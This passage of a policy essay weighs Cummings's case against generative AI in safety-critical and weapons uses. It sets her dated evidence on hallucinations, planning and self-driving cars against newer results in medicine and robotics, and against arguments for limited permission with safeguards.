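Much of Cummings's evidence comes from GPT-4 and models of about the same age. She cites tests in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found a successful route in 10–15%. She also writes that generative AI struggles with mathematics, which is no longer true. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

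Language models can now also control machines, but not dependably. Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

The hallucination rates she quotes, such as 58% for GPT-4 on legal questions, are too high for current models on similar tasks. Engineers can also make a model's answers repeat exactly, so she is wrong that neural networks must give a different output every time. Her claim that no self-driving car truly drives itself is out of date, because Waymo's driverless cars have since built up the safety record described earlier. They still have trouble with unusual situations. Fortune reported that California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure.

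Her central point about prediction still holds, but less strongly. Detectors can now flag many hallucinations but still miss others, especially on unfamiliar material. An enemy will try to create the unfamiliar situations in which both models and detectors are weakest. The evidence that people miss errors in fluent advice has also grown stronger since she wrote.

The condition for ending the ban is less clear. Cummings does not say how well a method must predict hallucinations, so the two sides could disagree about whether a detector that catches 70% of them is good enough. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for weapons, but recommends strict governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons "rather than outright bans".

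### The case for permission

Defenders of wider use point to human error. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired. Cummings quotes Elbaum and Panter, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that AI should operate "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". Others want limits short of a ban. Marcus objects to generative AI in weapons with no human in the loop. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* (2025), by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, proposes rules based on how a weapon behaves.

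Language models are easiest to compare with people in medicine. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes, one by the scribe and one by a clinician for the same appointment. The scribe's notes scored higher for overall quality, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, but the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67. With so few notes, the accuracy gap may be due to chance, but a hospital should not assume that a more complete note is more accurate.

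A ban on every safety-critical use would cover Penda Health's alert tool, which meets Cummings's definition because bad advice could injure a patient. Yet clinicians who had the tool made fewer diagnostic errors. Whether patients recovered better is still uncertain, but the clinicians' lower error rate is a strong argument against a ban that covers the tool.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for weapons. An average error rate would also hide how differently mistakes are distributed among people and software. The mistakes of 1,000 operators who each misjudge 2% of vehicles will usually be scattered, but if 1,000 drones run the same model and it misclassifies a certain type of ambulance as a missile launcher, every drone that encounters one may make the same mistake on the same day.

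Supporters of permission also rely on narrow roles and independent safeguards, the same limits Pan and colleagues propose for early use of any AI system. Just as a hospital can set a fixed dose limit, a program could block a weapon from attacking outside an approved area or hitting buildings on a protected list. But no list can show whether a truck inside the area carries soldiers or refugees. Whether such safeguards catch enough errors is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for each weapon.

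The two sides also disagree about what counts as safe enough. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want society to decide how much risk to accept, and warn against setting weaker thresholds for AI than those that already govern nuclear and defence systems. People who compare a model with an exhausted soldier will accept a much higher failure rate.

Cummings concedes that developers probably cannot make these systems reliable through simulation alone, which is the strongest practical objection to her proposal. Waymo found many of its cars' weaknesses on public roads, where state agencies accepted some risk to bystanders. She opposes accepting that risk with weapons and proposes physical test ranges, paid for jointly by government and industry. Nobody has yet shown that a range could reproduce war, including an enemy trying to deceive the system,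 well enough to replace experience in the field.
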